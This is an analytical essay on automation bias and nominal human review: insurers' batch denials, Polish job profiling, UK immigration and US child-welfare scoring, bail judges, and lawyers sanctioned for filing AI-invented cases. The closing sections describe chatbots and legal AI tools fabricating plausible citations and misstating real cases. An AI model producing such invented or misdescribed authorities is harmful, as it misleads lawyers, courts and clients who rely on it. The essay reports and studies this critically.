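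The AI Act is the only one of the four that addresses automation bias by name, but the awareness it calls for may be a weak remedy. In Skitka's simulated flights, awareness reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Nor can awareness help a reviewer who already knows that the output is wrong and signs to protect her job. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, but a caseworker who overrides too many scores without reporting a breach would not qualify.

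The SCHUFA judgment may be more demanding, because its test depends on what role the score played and not just on whether a person signed. A target like naviHealth's would be good evidence that staff relied heavily on the prediction. European data-protection authorities had already advised that the human review must be more than a token gesture and must be done by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, but they did not say how long it should take.

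### The doctor who read the files

Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna for nearly 15 years, did the kind of review that these laws seem meant to require. She handled requests for approval before treatment, not PxDx claims. Nurses sent her cases that they had marked for denial or were unsure about, and she checked guidelines, medical studies and patients' records. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), Day said she found growing numbers of errors in the nurses' work. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a denial.

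Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on decisions, and Day cleared fewer cases than many of her peers. She said the way to "hit your numbers" was to "deny, deny, deny." In late 2020, by her account, her bosses warned her to work faster or risk being fired, and put her on a performance plan.

A target that counts only completed cases can still favour denials. Suppose accepting a nurse's recommended denial takes four minutes and researching a case properly takes 20. A doctor who must average eight minutes per case can research only one case in four and has to accept the recommended denial in the other three.

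Older federal regulations under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law, bar most private health plans from basing hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely a reviewer is to support denials. This would rule out a bonus for each denial, but probably not a target for speed. Anyone challenging a speed target under these regulations would have to show that the employer was in effect selecting reviewers who deny more.

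Lawmakers could set a minimum time per case, but a doctor could meet it by leaving a file open without reading it, much as MedTech's staff met their quota with pointless queries. A fixed minimum would also waste time on easy cases. Tests that use cases with known errors would be harder to pass without doing the work. Regulators could also require insurers to disclose their targets and forbid them to discipline a reviewer for overrides that an independent doctor finds justified.

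Congress was still considering AI legislation in May 2026, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). One House bill would stop health insurers from presuming that an AI's output is valid and require a human to evaluate the patient independently, according to Skeete's *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*. Insurers would also have to give the reviewer's credentials in denial notices. Skeete's summary includes no provisions on reviewers' time, targets or pay. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

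### Whether a required signature makes matters worse

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that such rules can do harm. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies expect. The policies still reassure the public, so agencies can adopt flawed tools that they might otherwise have had to justify, and then blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. Green proposes that an agency show that a tool is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public be able to review this justification before the agency uses the tool.

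Green wrote about governments, but much of his argument applies to PxDx. State laws required a doctor's review, and the doctors' signatures let Cigna say there had been one. A former executive recalled that colleagues thought the plan might fall into a legal grey zone, and that Cigna's lawyers approved it. Without the signatures, Cigna would have had to defend automatic medical denials openly.

The lawsuit, however, shows that a human review requirement can give customers grounds to sue even when a company satisfies it only on paper. Drozd let the case continue because Cigna's plans and California law both required a human decision. Without those requirements, the plaintiffs would have had to argue, test by test, that the matching rules were medically unsound.

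Supporters of human review can also reply to Green that a named reviewer gives people someone to challenge. Van Terheyden's letter had Dopke's name on it, and because Cigna kept its counts by doctor, reporters could show that she had denied about 60,000 other claims in a month. They could not have done this with an unsigned letter from a computer. But van Terheyden needed an independent reviewer to get his bill paid, and a company could offer one even if no human had signed the first denial.

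Naming the reviewer can also misplace the blame. Dopke did not design PxDx, and ProPublica's account doesn't show how much freedom she had to refuse the batches. If 5% of patients appealed, as Cigna expected, about 15,000 of the 300,000 would have challenged their denials. The other 285,000 would have depended on whatever review came before the denial letter.

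## Caseworkers who can override a score

Cigna's doctors handled cases in batches and had almost no occasion to disagree with the software. In many public offices, officials see one person's case at a time, and the rules let them reject the computer's result. How often they reject it varies enormously.

### Poland's three profiles

From May 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles by how ready they seemed for work. Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance* explains that the profile determined which kinds of help a person could get, such as vocational training or an apprenticeship.

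The software used data such as where the person lived and any disability, plus 15 items from an interview. Counsellors asked questions that sounded open-ended, but they had to match each reply to an answer on a preset list. A question about the main obstacle to finding work, for example, had 22 permitted answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised counsellors to hide the list so that people could not tailor their replies.

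About 2% of unemployed people were assigned to profile I, 65% to profile II and 33% to profile III, which was for those furthest from work. *Profiling help for an unemployed person* describes the help offered to people detached from the labour market as symbolic.

Counsellors at Polish job centres could override the computer's result, but they changed just under 1 in 100, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Mostly they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared repercussions from their supervisors. The ministry had called the tool advisory but also wanted job centres to decide more uniformly, and a counsellor who changed many profiles would have worked against that uniformity.

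The low override rate probably doesn't mean that the tool was good, because job-centre employees complained that the profiles stopped them from offering suitable help. But the 1% may understate counsellors' influence, since a counsellor who expected a bad result could have picked a different answer from the list without the statistics recording an override. According to HIIG, unemployed people also tried to game the system.

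Poland abolished the profiles in June 2019, after criticism from the Constitutional Tribunal, the Ombudsman and job-centre staff. By then, profiling had become routine.

### Writing a reason only to say no

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC, to suggest which immigration action an official should consider next. Officials have used it since 2019–20, according to Eastern Eye (2024). The campaign group Privacy International spent a year getting documents about it through freedom of information requests.

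In *Automating the hostile environment*, Privacy International reports that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group fears that officials with targets and backlogs will accept recommendations without much thought, but it gives no figure for how often they do.

Five minutes of typing should not stop a conscientious official from rejecting a recommendation that she knows is wrong. It has more effect when she is unsure. Suppose she has read the record and puts the chance that the recommendation is wrong at q. A mistake in either direction matters to her as much as W minutes of her time, and a rejection takes o minutes to explain. Accepting has an expected burden of qW, and rejecting has one of (1 − q)W + o. She should therefore reject when

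q > 1/2 + o/(2W)

If she didn't have to explain a rejection, she would reject any recommendation that was more likely wrong than right. With o at 5 and W at 20, she rejects only when q is above 62.5%. She accepts recommendations with q between 50% and 62.5%, although she thinks each one is probably wrong. This may not be laziness, because she could spend the five minutes on somebody else's case. If W is 200, the threshold is only 51.25%, so the extra effort matters most when each decision seems minor.

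The Home Office's reply appears in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's regulator for data protection and access to public records. The department said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because an official must still enter it in the main casework system. The department also said that IPIC only helps decide which case to work on next, and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail.

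The Commissioner accepted this account, but was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents and did not test how officials behave. Officials could also have no target for acceptances but still have one for cases completed. The second step protects people only if somebody looks at the case afresh, and it could make matters worse if it leads officials to treat the first step as unimportant. In the example, that would mean a smaller W and more doubtful acceptances.

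Privacy International disputes the department's description of the tool's scope, citing training materials that mention bail conditions and deportations. In August 2025 it took its objections to the regulator in a formal complaint about IPIC and a second tool (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*).

Written reasons for rejecting the tool's recommendations can reveal its faults and discourage careless overrides. The Home Office could ask officials to spend a minute writing a reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation. That would remove the time saved by accepting, but an official with 50 cases a day would spend 50 minutes writing reasons.

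### A hotline that showed the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child neglect or abuse the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The original version scored the chance that a court would remove a child from home and the chance that someone would report the child again, then displayed the higher score. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen labeled an investigation "mandatory", and only a supervisor could decide against it.

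For more than a year, a fault put wrong information into some of the scores. Database queries returned zeros instead of the correct values, so a family with a long history could look like one with none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the tool should have shown them.

Staff investigated 66% of the reports that the screen marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated reports that should have been marked mandatory about equally often, whatever score the screen showed.

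Staff took some account of the tool. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have received the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such reports, while the share of all reports investigated stayed at about 45%.

This comparison is limited because the corrected score, which is what the software should have displayed, may itself be wrong about the child. But investigators' later decisions support the same conclusion. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others. Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale, and those mistakes put families through needless investigations.

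De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners were helped by still being able to hear the allegation and open the family's records, where the correct history remained visible. Most had also learned the job without a score, an advantage that may fade. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced screeners at a child-abuse hotline followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool existed. The senior staff also sent far more reports for investigation, so relying less on the scores did not necessarily mean they judged better.

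### Screeners and the racial gap

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the county's actual decisions with what would have happened if it had investigated every report scoring 15 or more. After the county supplied better data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations.

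| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Staff kept most of the tool's disparity out of their decisions, but the gap between the two groups of children was barely smaller than before the tool arrived. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the decisions were better, because the groups might have faced different risks. In the original data, the tool alone would have been right 51.0% of the time, compared with 46.5% for staff. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about which was more accurate.

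Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors. Many thought the tool scored families who had used public services too high, because those families left more records. Some deliberately adjusted for racial bias in who gets reported, while others said they paid no attention to race. One supervisor called the smaller racial gap "not the intention, just the outcome."

In one case, a child with a long record of public services scored 20. The screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing. The score might have been a good prediction for similar families, but it did not measure whether an investigation would help this child, which was what the screener had to decide.

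### What differed between the offices

A randomised trial in Colorado gives the clearest evidence that staff can use a score well without simply following it. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children whose families had been reported to a county agency. For a random selection of families, the teams deciding whether to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20, which they could ignore without professional consequences.

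Children in families with an available score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That result could be chance (p = 0.068), but a broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also improved (p = 0.046). The teams chose different families to investigate within each level of risk, but didn't investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores. Their investigators found injuries more often. Notes from the meetings suggest that when a score summed up the family's history, the teams talked more about what had changed and who was looking after the children.

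| Office | Departing from the output | What staff could see beyond it | Time for each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Allowed, but staff feared supervisors | The interview | Too little to consider decisions in detail |
| Home Office (IPIC) | Written reason | Casework records | Disputed |
| Allegheny hotline | Supervisor's approval and a documented reason for the highest scores | The allegation and county records | Some time to look up records |
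| Colorado teams | Free | The allegation, records and colleagues' knowledge | A group discussion, at least 15 minutes in about a quarter of cases |

Allegheny also made it harder to reject a score than to accept it, at least for the highest scores. Yet staff declined to investigate 34% of the reports marked for mandatory investigation in De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, and 21% in Cheng and colleagues' data, which covered a longer period and used corrected scores. So staff don't always accept a score just because rejecting it takes more work. Much may depend on the supervisor. A Polish counsellor expected trouble from hers, whereas Allegheny's screeners and supervisors worked in one room and discussed doubtful reports together.

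The information staff had probably mattered as well. In Allegheny and Colorado, the scores summarised a family's past, and staff also had the allegation, which concerned the present. Polish counsellors spoke with the person, but the software had already reduced the conversation to preset answers.

The evidence on workload is weaker. De-Arteaga and colleagues say screeners had time to inspect the records, but a later study of the same hotline notes that screeners may lack time to review them in detail. Nobody has compared caseloads across these offices or varied one condition at a time, so we can't say with confidence which condition mattered most.

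### When the override is the mistake

The evidence from American courts is much less favorable to overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines judges who decide whether defendants should stay in jail before trial. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers developed new methods to evaluate the judges' decisions. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than chance.

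Random overrides add many errors when the tool is usually right. Suppose it makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and an official reverses 100 at random. On average, she corrects 10 errors and creates 90 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 180. The total stays at 100 only if half of her overrides correct errors.

The results from the hotline and the courts can both be right. Signs of the fault in Allegheny could be seen in the records. A tool that works as designed also makes mistakes, because people are hard to predict, but the file may contain no sign of them. Catching a wrong input is much easier than predicting better than a statistical model. Still, the remaining 10% of judges did beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, according to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, so a ban on overrides would also prevent some good ones.

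Professionals who can override a score can also treat similar people differently. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions, some made with a recommendation and some without. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. But judges did not follow the recommendations equally, and in an earlier draft, Albright (2023) found that this widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

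McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the judges' behaviour changed even when the risk predictions did not. Albright argues that this is because a recommendation protects the judge from blame if a released defendant later offends. In the nurse's inequality, F would be smaller for an error that the tool had recommended. That is a reason to worry about wrongful denials, but the same protection can help the person affected, because a nurse under pressure to save money could approve care at less personal risk if the software had recommended it.

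More public scrutiny does not seem to make judges use the tools better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon after the election, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Voters can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but they can't tell which jailed defendants would not have committed one.

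Newer evidence from Allegheny also supports some limits on discretion. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined nearly 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, reports involving Black children were about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. The tool reduced the gap by 3.3 points, mainly among high-risk reports, where investigation was usually the default. Differences between individual screeners also narrowed.

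Staff also made fewer serious misses, in which they declined to investigate a report and a child entered foster care within six months. After the tool was introduced, these fell from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports involving Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports involving white children. But more of the highest-risk reports led to investigations that did not end in foster care. These investigations may have burdened families needlessly or got them useful help.

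Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool under contract with the county. The study also compares periods before and after the tool was introduced, so other changes could have helped narrow the racial gap, although the gap had shown no sign of narrowing beforehand.

This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues, who compared staff using the tool with the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff using the tool with staff working without it. Staff using the tool did better in both comparisons. But their improvement over unaided staff came largely where the county had made it harder to disagree with the tool, which complicates the case for removing every obstacle to an override.

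### When deference is the more ethical choice

A caseworker who defers to the score to save herself a phone call has a different motive from one who defers because overriding it would probably make things worse. The second may need moral motivation, because it can be unpleasant to set aside a strong impression of the person in front of her.

How sure she should be before overriding depends on who bears the mistake. Let A be the harm from wrongly accepting the recommendation and R the harm from wrongly rejecting it. Leaving aside her own burden, she should override when

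q > R/(A + R)

If a wrongful denial of home care and an unnecessary approval do equal harm, a nurse should override a recommendation only when it is more likely wrong than right. But suppose a wrongful denial does 200 units of harm and an unnecessary approval does 20, including the loss to other patients who could have used the money. The nurse should then overturn a recommended denial if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 20/220, or about 9%, and a recommended approval only if that chance exceeds about 91%. Her overrides of denials could do more good than harm overall even if most of them were mistaken, so it would be unfair to judge her by how many of her decisions were correct.

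The physiotherapist's note in file 17 records a specific fact about the patient, so it easily clears the 9% threshold. A feeling that another patient is exaggerating would fall far short of 91%, so the nurse should let that patient's approval stand.

When the harms are more evenly balanced, as they may be in some bail cases, an official should usually defer to the tool if she has read the file, knows nothing relevant that the tool lacks, and has no record of beating it. This assumes that someone has tested the tool on the outcome that matters. Even a good score may work poorly as a rule that officials must follow. In simulations of the Colorado decisions, Grimon and Mills found no clear benefit from making the teams follow the score more closely.

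Few officials can tell on their own whether they are like the 10% of judges who improve on the algorithm. A judge seldom learns how a different decision would have turned out, and Allegheny's screeners did not routinely learn what happened to families after their recommendations. An agency that wants its staff to defer for good reasons would have to tell them how often the tool is wrong, in which kinds of cases, and how their own overrides have turned out.

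## Lawyers who filed invented cases

Hundreds of lawyers have filed documents citing court decisions that an AI tool made up. Yet a lawyer can usually find out in a minute whether a precedent exists, whereas a caseworker may never learn whether a score was right about a family.

A chatbot writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, as the legal software company LeanLaw explains, so it can name a case without having any record of it. American citations make this easy because they follow a strict pattern of two names, a volume number, a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. One brief filed in a federal appeals court cited a case that does not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742 (9th Cir. 2022)". Every part of the citation is plausible. Merrick Garland was attorney general in 2022, so immigrants' appeals from that year usually carry his name, and the volume number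 is about right for the date.

### A minute to look up, hours to read

Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs a free website that shows whether a citation leads to a real case. It can't show whether the case supports the lawyer's point. Checking that takes a careful read, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, looking up each citation takes one minute, and reading each case takes 20. Confirming that all 30 exist takes half an hour, but confirming that they say what the brief claims takes ten hours. A lawyer who skips the reading can still catch invented cases by looking up the citations, so lack of time is a poor excuse for citing an invented case and a better one for misdescribing a real one.

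Misdescribed cases may be a larger problem than invented ones. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which AI tools that search legal documents before answering still gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those tests date from 2024, and the tools have improved. But Hicks describes newer tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or made concessions their client didn't need to make, which no database lookup will catch.

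### Who gets caught

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. He had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Hicks reported a few days earlier that most cases involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. On 12 October, the legal-technology vendor Vaquill counted 1,492 cases in the United States, of which 587 (39%) involved lawyers.

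In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (October 2025), Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases from the database, involving 129 firms and public offices. Solo practices made up 50.4% of the 129, and firms with 2 to 25 lawyers another 39.5%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

The finding that 90% came from small practices partly reflects how many lawyers work in them. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices but gives no figure. The American Bar Foundation's old but detailed count for 2005 found that, of lawyers in private practice, about 49% worked alone and about 75% worked in offices of 20 or fewer. By those figures, solo lawyers appear in the database roughly in proportion to their share of private practice, and the excess comes from firms of 2 to 25.

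If small practices have 75% of lawyers and account for 90% of the incidents, their rate per lawyer is three times that of larger firms: (90/75) ÷ (10/25). If their true share of lawyers is 85%, the ratio falls to about 1.6. Even that may exaggerate the difference, because many lawyers at large firms negotiate contracts and never file a brief, and those who do file often work in teams. Large firms can also pay someone to check citations. Pfefferkorn thinks small practices turn to AI because of heavy caseloads and limited support, which is plausible, but the data don't include workload.

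### What lawyers told the courts

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* is based on formal explanations and apologies that reporters pulled from court records. The reasons often overlap.

| Reason given | Example |
|---|---|
| Deadline | Lawyers in Michigan were preparing about 1,500 pages of exhibits due by midnight when, they said, their internet connection failed |
| Caseload | An Indiana lawyer with a busy schedule and three days to file had no time to review a paralegal's draft carefully |
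| Family emergency | A New York lawyer whose husband had recently died did not check the citations in a clerk's draft |
| Reliance on assistants | A Florida lawyer working for free hired a paralegal to draft an appeal brief and filed it without reviewing the cases |
| Ignorance | A Louisiana lawyer said she had verified her citations with a Westlaw tool without realising that it used AI |

404 Media found that lawyers most often blamed their assistants. In the nurse's inequality, deadlines, caseloads and bereavement all raise c, the burden of checking. Ignorance lowers the lawyer's estimate of p, the chance that something is wrong, and so does believing that an assistant has already checked. The most common excuse is therefore only indirectly about efficiency, in that a lawyer may have delegated the work to save time.

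This is weak evidence of what caused the errors. The experiments on time pressure make hurry a plausible reason, but a lawyer explaining herself to a judge has a strong motive to give the reason that sounds most forgivable. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 cases and found that candour, delay, concealment and blame-shifting often affected how severe the consequences were. Nobody has compared these lawyers with others who had three days to file and submitted a brief with no invented cases. An admission that makes the lawyer look worse deserves more weight, and two court orders from June 2026 contain several such admissions.

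### Four lawyers removed in Mississippi

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (Northern District of Mississippi, 2026), Tom Withers sued a small city over legal fees. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find six of the cases cited in the two sides' filings. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who drafted its documents and a Mississippi lawyer who also signed them.

Kathleen Wilson, who represented Withers, had used a drafting program called First Drafts. She said she had not known that AI could invent cases. Aycock didn't believe her, because courts around the country had dealt with the problem so many times.

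Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, had reason to know that she should check what her firm's research software produced. She was a partner in a Texas firm whose policy required lawyers to verify the software's output, and most of the training courses she took in 2025 had covered AI. She told the judge that the software was built for the states where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. When Aycock expressed concern, Williams said that the software was supposed to cover the region after all.

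Neither of the local lawyers knew that their colleagues had used AI. Shauncey Ridgeway discussed the substance of the drafts with Wilson but did not check the citations. Mark McClinton had let Williams put his signature on earlier filings without reading them, and he accepted that she had reason to think she could do so again. The review was nominal, and the second signature gave the court no more protection than the co-pilots gave in Skitka's flights.

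Aycock found that the two drafters had acted in bad faith and that the two local lawyers had been careless. She removed all four from the case. She fined Wilson $2,500 and Williams $3,500 and barred both from her court for two years. Ridgeway and McClinton each had to pay $1,000.

The clients suffered too. Aycock had cancelled the trial set for March, and both sides now had 60 days to find new lawyers. Unless Withers found one or told the court he would represent himself, he would lose his case without a hearing on its merits.

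### Two immigration lawyers suspended in California

The citation to "Eduardo v. Garland" came from Sethi Law Group, an immigration firm in California. In *LNU v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026), the federal appeals court for the western states explained how the citation got into the firm's filing. Law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the legal arguments in the firm's briefs. Mike Sethi signed the briefs, but he and his colleague William Rounds admitted that they "do not normally vet citations". The firm prohibited AI and told the writers to check their own work.

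This looks more like a business practice than a lapse of attention. Having a licensed lawyer read a brief is an expensive part of preparing it, and the firm's routine did not include that step. The court did not examine the firm's caseload or fees, so the firm's reasons can only be inferred. But after the court threatened discipline, the firm hired a licensed lawyer to read every brief the graduates wrote, which suggests that it could have paid for checking earlier.

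The lawyers then made things much worse. Rounds noticed two bad citations while preparing for a hearing. Sethi told the court that they were typographical errors and offered two real cases with similar names, neither of which supported the main points in the brief. At the hearing, Rounds repeatedly denied that anyone had used AI, then conceded minutes later that it was possible.

The court fined each man $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. It attributed the severity to their repeated lack of candour and said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised at the start. The suspension is therefore weak evidence of how the court would punish an honest lawyer who failed to check.

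Their clients, who were seeking asylum, still won the appeal. The government's lawyers had not pointed out the invented cases in their reply, although an opponent has the most reason to check. Sethi had cited the same nonexistent "Eduardo v. Garland" in a brief for another client.

### Whether heavier sanctions work

Students in the flight simulators checked more when they expected to answer for their accuracy, so the threat of a sanction ought to help. Suppose that looking up the citations in a brief costs a lawyer $150 of working time, that 5% of her AI-drafted briefs contain an invented case, and that courts notice half of those. A $2,500 fine then has an expected cost of 0.05 × 0.5 × 2,500 = $62.50 per brief, which is less than the cost of checking. If she also faced a suspension that would cost her $50,000 in lost work, the expected cost would rise to about $1,300.

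If she thinks that only one brief in 10,000 contains an invented case, the fine and the suspension together have an expected cost to her of $2.63. Heavier penalties have little effect on a lawyer who thinks the tool is safe. Publicity about the penalties might have more effect if it corrects her estimate of the risk.

Some lawyers repeat the mistake after learning the risk first-hand. In March 2026, two months after apologising to Aycock, Wilson filed two documents containing invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court it wouldn't happen again and then broke the promise. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, one of them in four cases within 30 days. These examples show that a warning can fail, but not how often, because lawyers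 who heeded one would not appear in the database a second time.

Penalties also vary widely. 404 Media mentions a $100 sanction in Hawaii and a $10,000 fine in California. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a case in which most of the judges on a federal appeals panel merely urged a lawyer to take more care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* counts 14 American decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. More lawyers were using AI, and judges had learned to look for invented cases, so the rise does not prove that sanctions failed. It might have been steeper without them.

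More recently the worldwide total, which includes people representing themselves, has begun to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely attributes the fall to better AI tools. Sanctions may have contributed, but most people in the database have no licence to lose, so the threat of suspension can't deter them.

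The fall may also be partly an illusion. The counts lag behind the filings because courts take time to respond. In *Withers*, seven months passed between the first tainted brief and the sanctions. Errors may also be taking forms that judges are less likely to notice. In February, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

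The database can't settle the matter because it covers only what courts noticed and wrote about. Charlotin himself thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. To measure the true rate, someone would have to check a random sample of briefs, including those nobody had questioned.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone were to works that did not exist. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit of legal briefs, comparing courts that had toughened their penalties with courts that hadn't, would test deterrence far better than counting scandals.

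### Carelessness, deference and bad faith

Jovchevski and colleagues find different faults in weak and strong automation bias. A person with weak bias never looks at the contrary evidence. She means no harm but should have known better. If she sees the evidence and defers to the tool anyway, her bias is strong, and she compromises her autonomy and her duty to use her own judgement.

Their example is a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. He knows the scoring system learned from data with too few such applicants, but he follows its high-risk label because the system has generally served him well. They argue that his lack of confidence in his own judgement does not excuse him, because he has a specific reason to distrust the score in this case.

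Lawyers who cite invented cases almost always show the weak form of bias, because someone who looked up "Eduardo v. Garland" and found nothing would hardly trust the chatbot over the law reports. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who wrongly believed that her AI platform was connected to Westlaw and checked its own citations. She trusted it too much, but her bias was still weak because she had not seen and dismissed any evidence against it. Strong bias is easier to imagine when the AI misdescribes a real case and a lawyer reads the decision, doubts the AI's summary and defers to it anyway.

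Jovchevski and colleagues don't blame people for failing to find evidence when the search would have been unreasonably burdensome. A one-minute lookup is a reasonable burden. Ten hours of reading before a three-day deadline might not be, but a lawyer can ask for more time, cite fewer cases or turn the client away. A law graduate working for Sethi probably had fewer choices.

Williams's conduct seems worse than negligence, because she knew the risk and ignored a rule her own firm had written to prevent it. "Reckless" may be the best word, though Aycock called it bad faith. Automation bias does not account for the false explanations Sethi and Rounds gave, because no tool was misleading them by then.

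### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the nearest human can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the system and the companies behind it, though the human may have had little control over what went wrong. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had shaped what they understood and how much practice they had at flying by hand.

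The idea fits Williams and Sethi badly, because both could have looked up the cases without anyone's permission. Cigna's doctors had not designed the batches they signed, whereas a lawyer who signs a brief often decides how the office prepares it. In *LNU*, the partners blamed unauthorised AI use by their unlicensed writers, but the court did not accept that responsibility ended with the writers. A rule that makes the signer answerable can therefore shift blame up to the person who controls the work.

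It can also shift blame from a firm to the employee who signs the brief. Imagine an associate whose firm requires her to read every case she cites and gives her six briefs a week. If the reading takes ten hours per brief, following the policy would take 60 hours a week before any writing. If she files an invented case, the firm can point to its policy, leaving her without an excuse. She still deserves some blame for skipping the one-minute lookups, but the firm deserves more blame than it is likely to get.

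Courts may reward a firm for having such a policy. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, the court spared a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay $2,500 personally. That lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, so he was not powerless. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, when he was told that his quotations did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. Sparing the firm may have been fair. But in a case like the associate's, a judge would need to ask how many briefs the firm expected her to file, as well as what its policy said.

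The companies that sell the tools were not on trial in any of these cases. Pfefferkorn argues that these companies share responsibility when their marketing hides a product's weaknesses, and that many lawyers had not understood that the tools could be wrong. Sellers have a duty to be honest even though lawyers have a duty to check, but judges at a sanctions hearing consider only the lawyer's duty.

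Elish's idea probably fits people representing themselves best. They accounted for 160 American cases in the data Pfefferkorn downloaded, more than lawyers did. Many can't afford a lawyer, and nobody has taught them that citations need checking. When a chatbot invents a case, the same person is blamed for filing it and suffers the damage to the lawsuit.
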